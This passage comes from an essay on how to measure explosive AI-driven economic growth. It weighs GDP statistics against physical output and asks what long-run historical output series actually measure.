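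### Official statistics or physical output

Erdil and Besiroglu tie their 30% threshold to figures from statistical agencies, so they consider whether explosive growth could occur without appearing in those figures. Agencies might include new products late, measure output too rarely to catch a short burst of growth, or make random errors when adjusting for quality. They think these problems are unlikely to hide explosive growth. Studies of the United States and other large economies found that first estimates of GDP were not systematically higher or lower than later ones, and agencies in a much richer world would have bigger budgets and better technology.

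The evidence from revisions is weaker than it seems, because later estimates use more complete data but much the same methods as early ones, so both could miss the same improvement in quality. Erdil and Besiroglu argue more convincingly that errors of unknown direction should widen a forecast. Someone confident of 30% growth should become less confident that agencies will report it, and someone confident of slow growth should consider a reported 30% more likely.

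Their argument also relies on an assumption that Trammell rejects. In the model they use to test whether a preference for human-made goods would stop explosive growth, GDP rises in exact proportion to people's utility, or how well off they are. The model gets this result by assuming the kind of tastes under which a continuously chained index works. Trammell's objection, which better data would not resolve, is that real tastes are different. A starving person spends a much larger share of income on basic food than a billionaire does.

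Binder doesn't convert his growth rates into GDP. He considers physical output the better guide because military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much industry can build, whatever the goods sell for. His method avoids the weighting problem once the economy has the right mix of industries, because every industry then doubles in the same time and old, new and chained prices all give the same growth rate. During the first years, machinery output grows much faster than electricity output, so there is no single physical growth rate.

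MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly define an industrial explosion in terms of manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure. They warn that major new products from AI could make GDP seriously ambiguous, and physical growth seems to them easier to measure. Steel and electricity are easier to measure, but combining steel, drones and chips into one total still requires weights, and the number of robots is a poor measure of what they can do.

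Trammell includes this ambiguity in his forecast. He gives about a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply will permanently hold back GDP before growth rises more than tenfold. His candidates include natural beaches, historical artefacts and the human touch. A ban on renting out beaches or artefacts would remove them from GDP and could make measured growth explode, though people would be worse off. If no such good holds growth back, his middle range for the peak growth rate runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. Overall, he thinks growth is about equally likely to peak above or below ten times its current rate, which is close to the 30% threshold. He says these odds are very imprecise.

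He concludes that different questions need different measures. Energy use would show how fast civilisation is using up its resources, while interest rates and the value people place on staying alive could help show how well off people are. GDP growth might remain a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people's attention follows their spending.

### What the ancient series measure

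The same questions apply to the series that Hanson and Roodman extrapolated. In Roodman's data, output rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, as population grew about 1,900-fold and income per head about 24-fold.

The part of growth that came from population is easier to interpret. Trammell describes the early economy as producing, in a sense, a single good, the bundle of food, clothing and other necessities that keeps a person alive. More people meant more of the same bundle, so the choice of prices hardly matters, though the data are poor.

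The 24-fold rise in income per head is much harder to define, because most of what people buy today did not exist for most of the period. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. If no number of horses could make its people as well off as a middle-class person today, there is no correct figure for how many times richer we are. One proposed solution is to ask what income would compensate someone for not having the new products, but here no income would be enough. De Long's fourfold allowance for new goods would turn 24-fold into nearly 100-fold, and we can't tell from the historical data whether that is too much or too little.

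Von Foerster and Kremer avoided this problem by fitting their curves to population, but Hanson and Roodman could not avoid it. The uncertain part of their data is the industrial period, which strongly affects Hanson's projection of the next doubling time and Roodman's date for infinite output. The writer John Wentworth, quoted in another comment on Trammell's 2025 post, argues that even the smoothness of modern GDP growth is little evidence against a sudden jump in technology, because goods that become extremely cheap lose weight in the index.

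What counts as output also changes when we extrapolate from ancient to future economies. The food that kept subsistence farmers alive was counted as output, so when their number doubled, the historical output series doubled too. If the number of AI workers doubled, statisticians would include the new computers (as investment) and whatever the AIs produced for final use, but they would treat the electricity that ran the AIs as an input to production, not as output. The machine population could therefore grow along the historical curve while measured world output grew more slowly.
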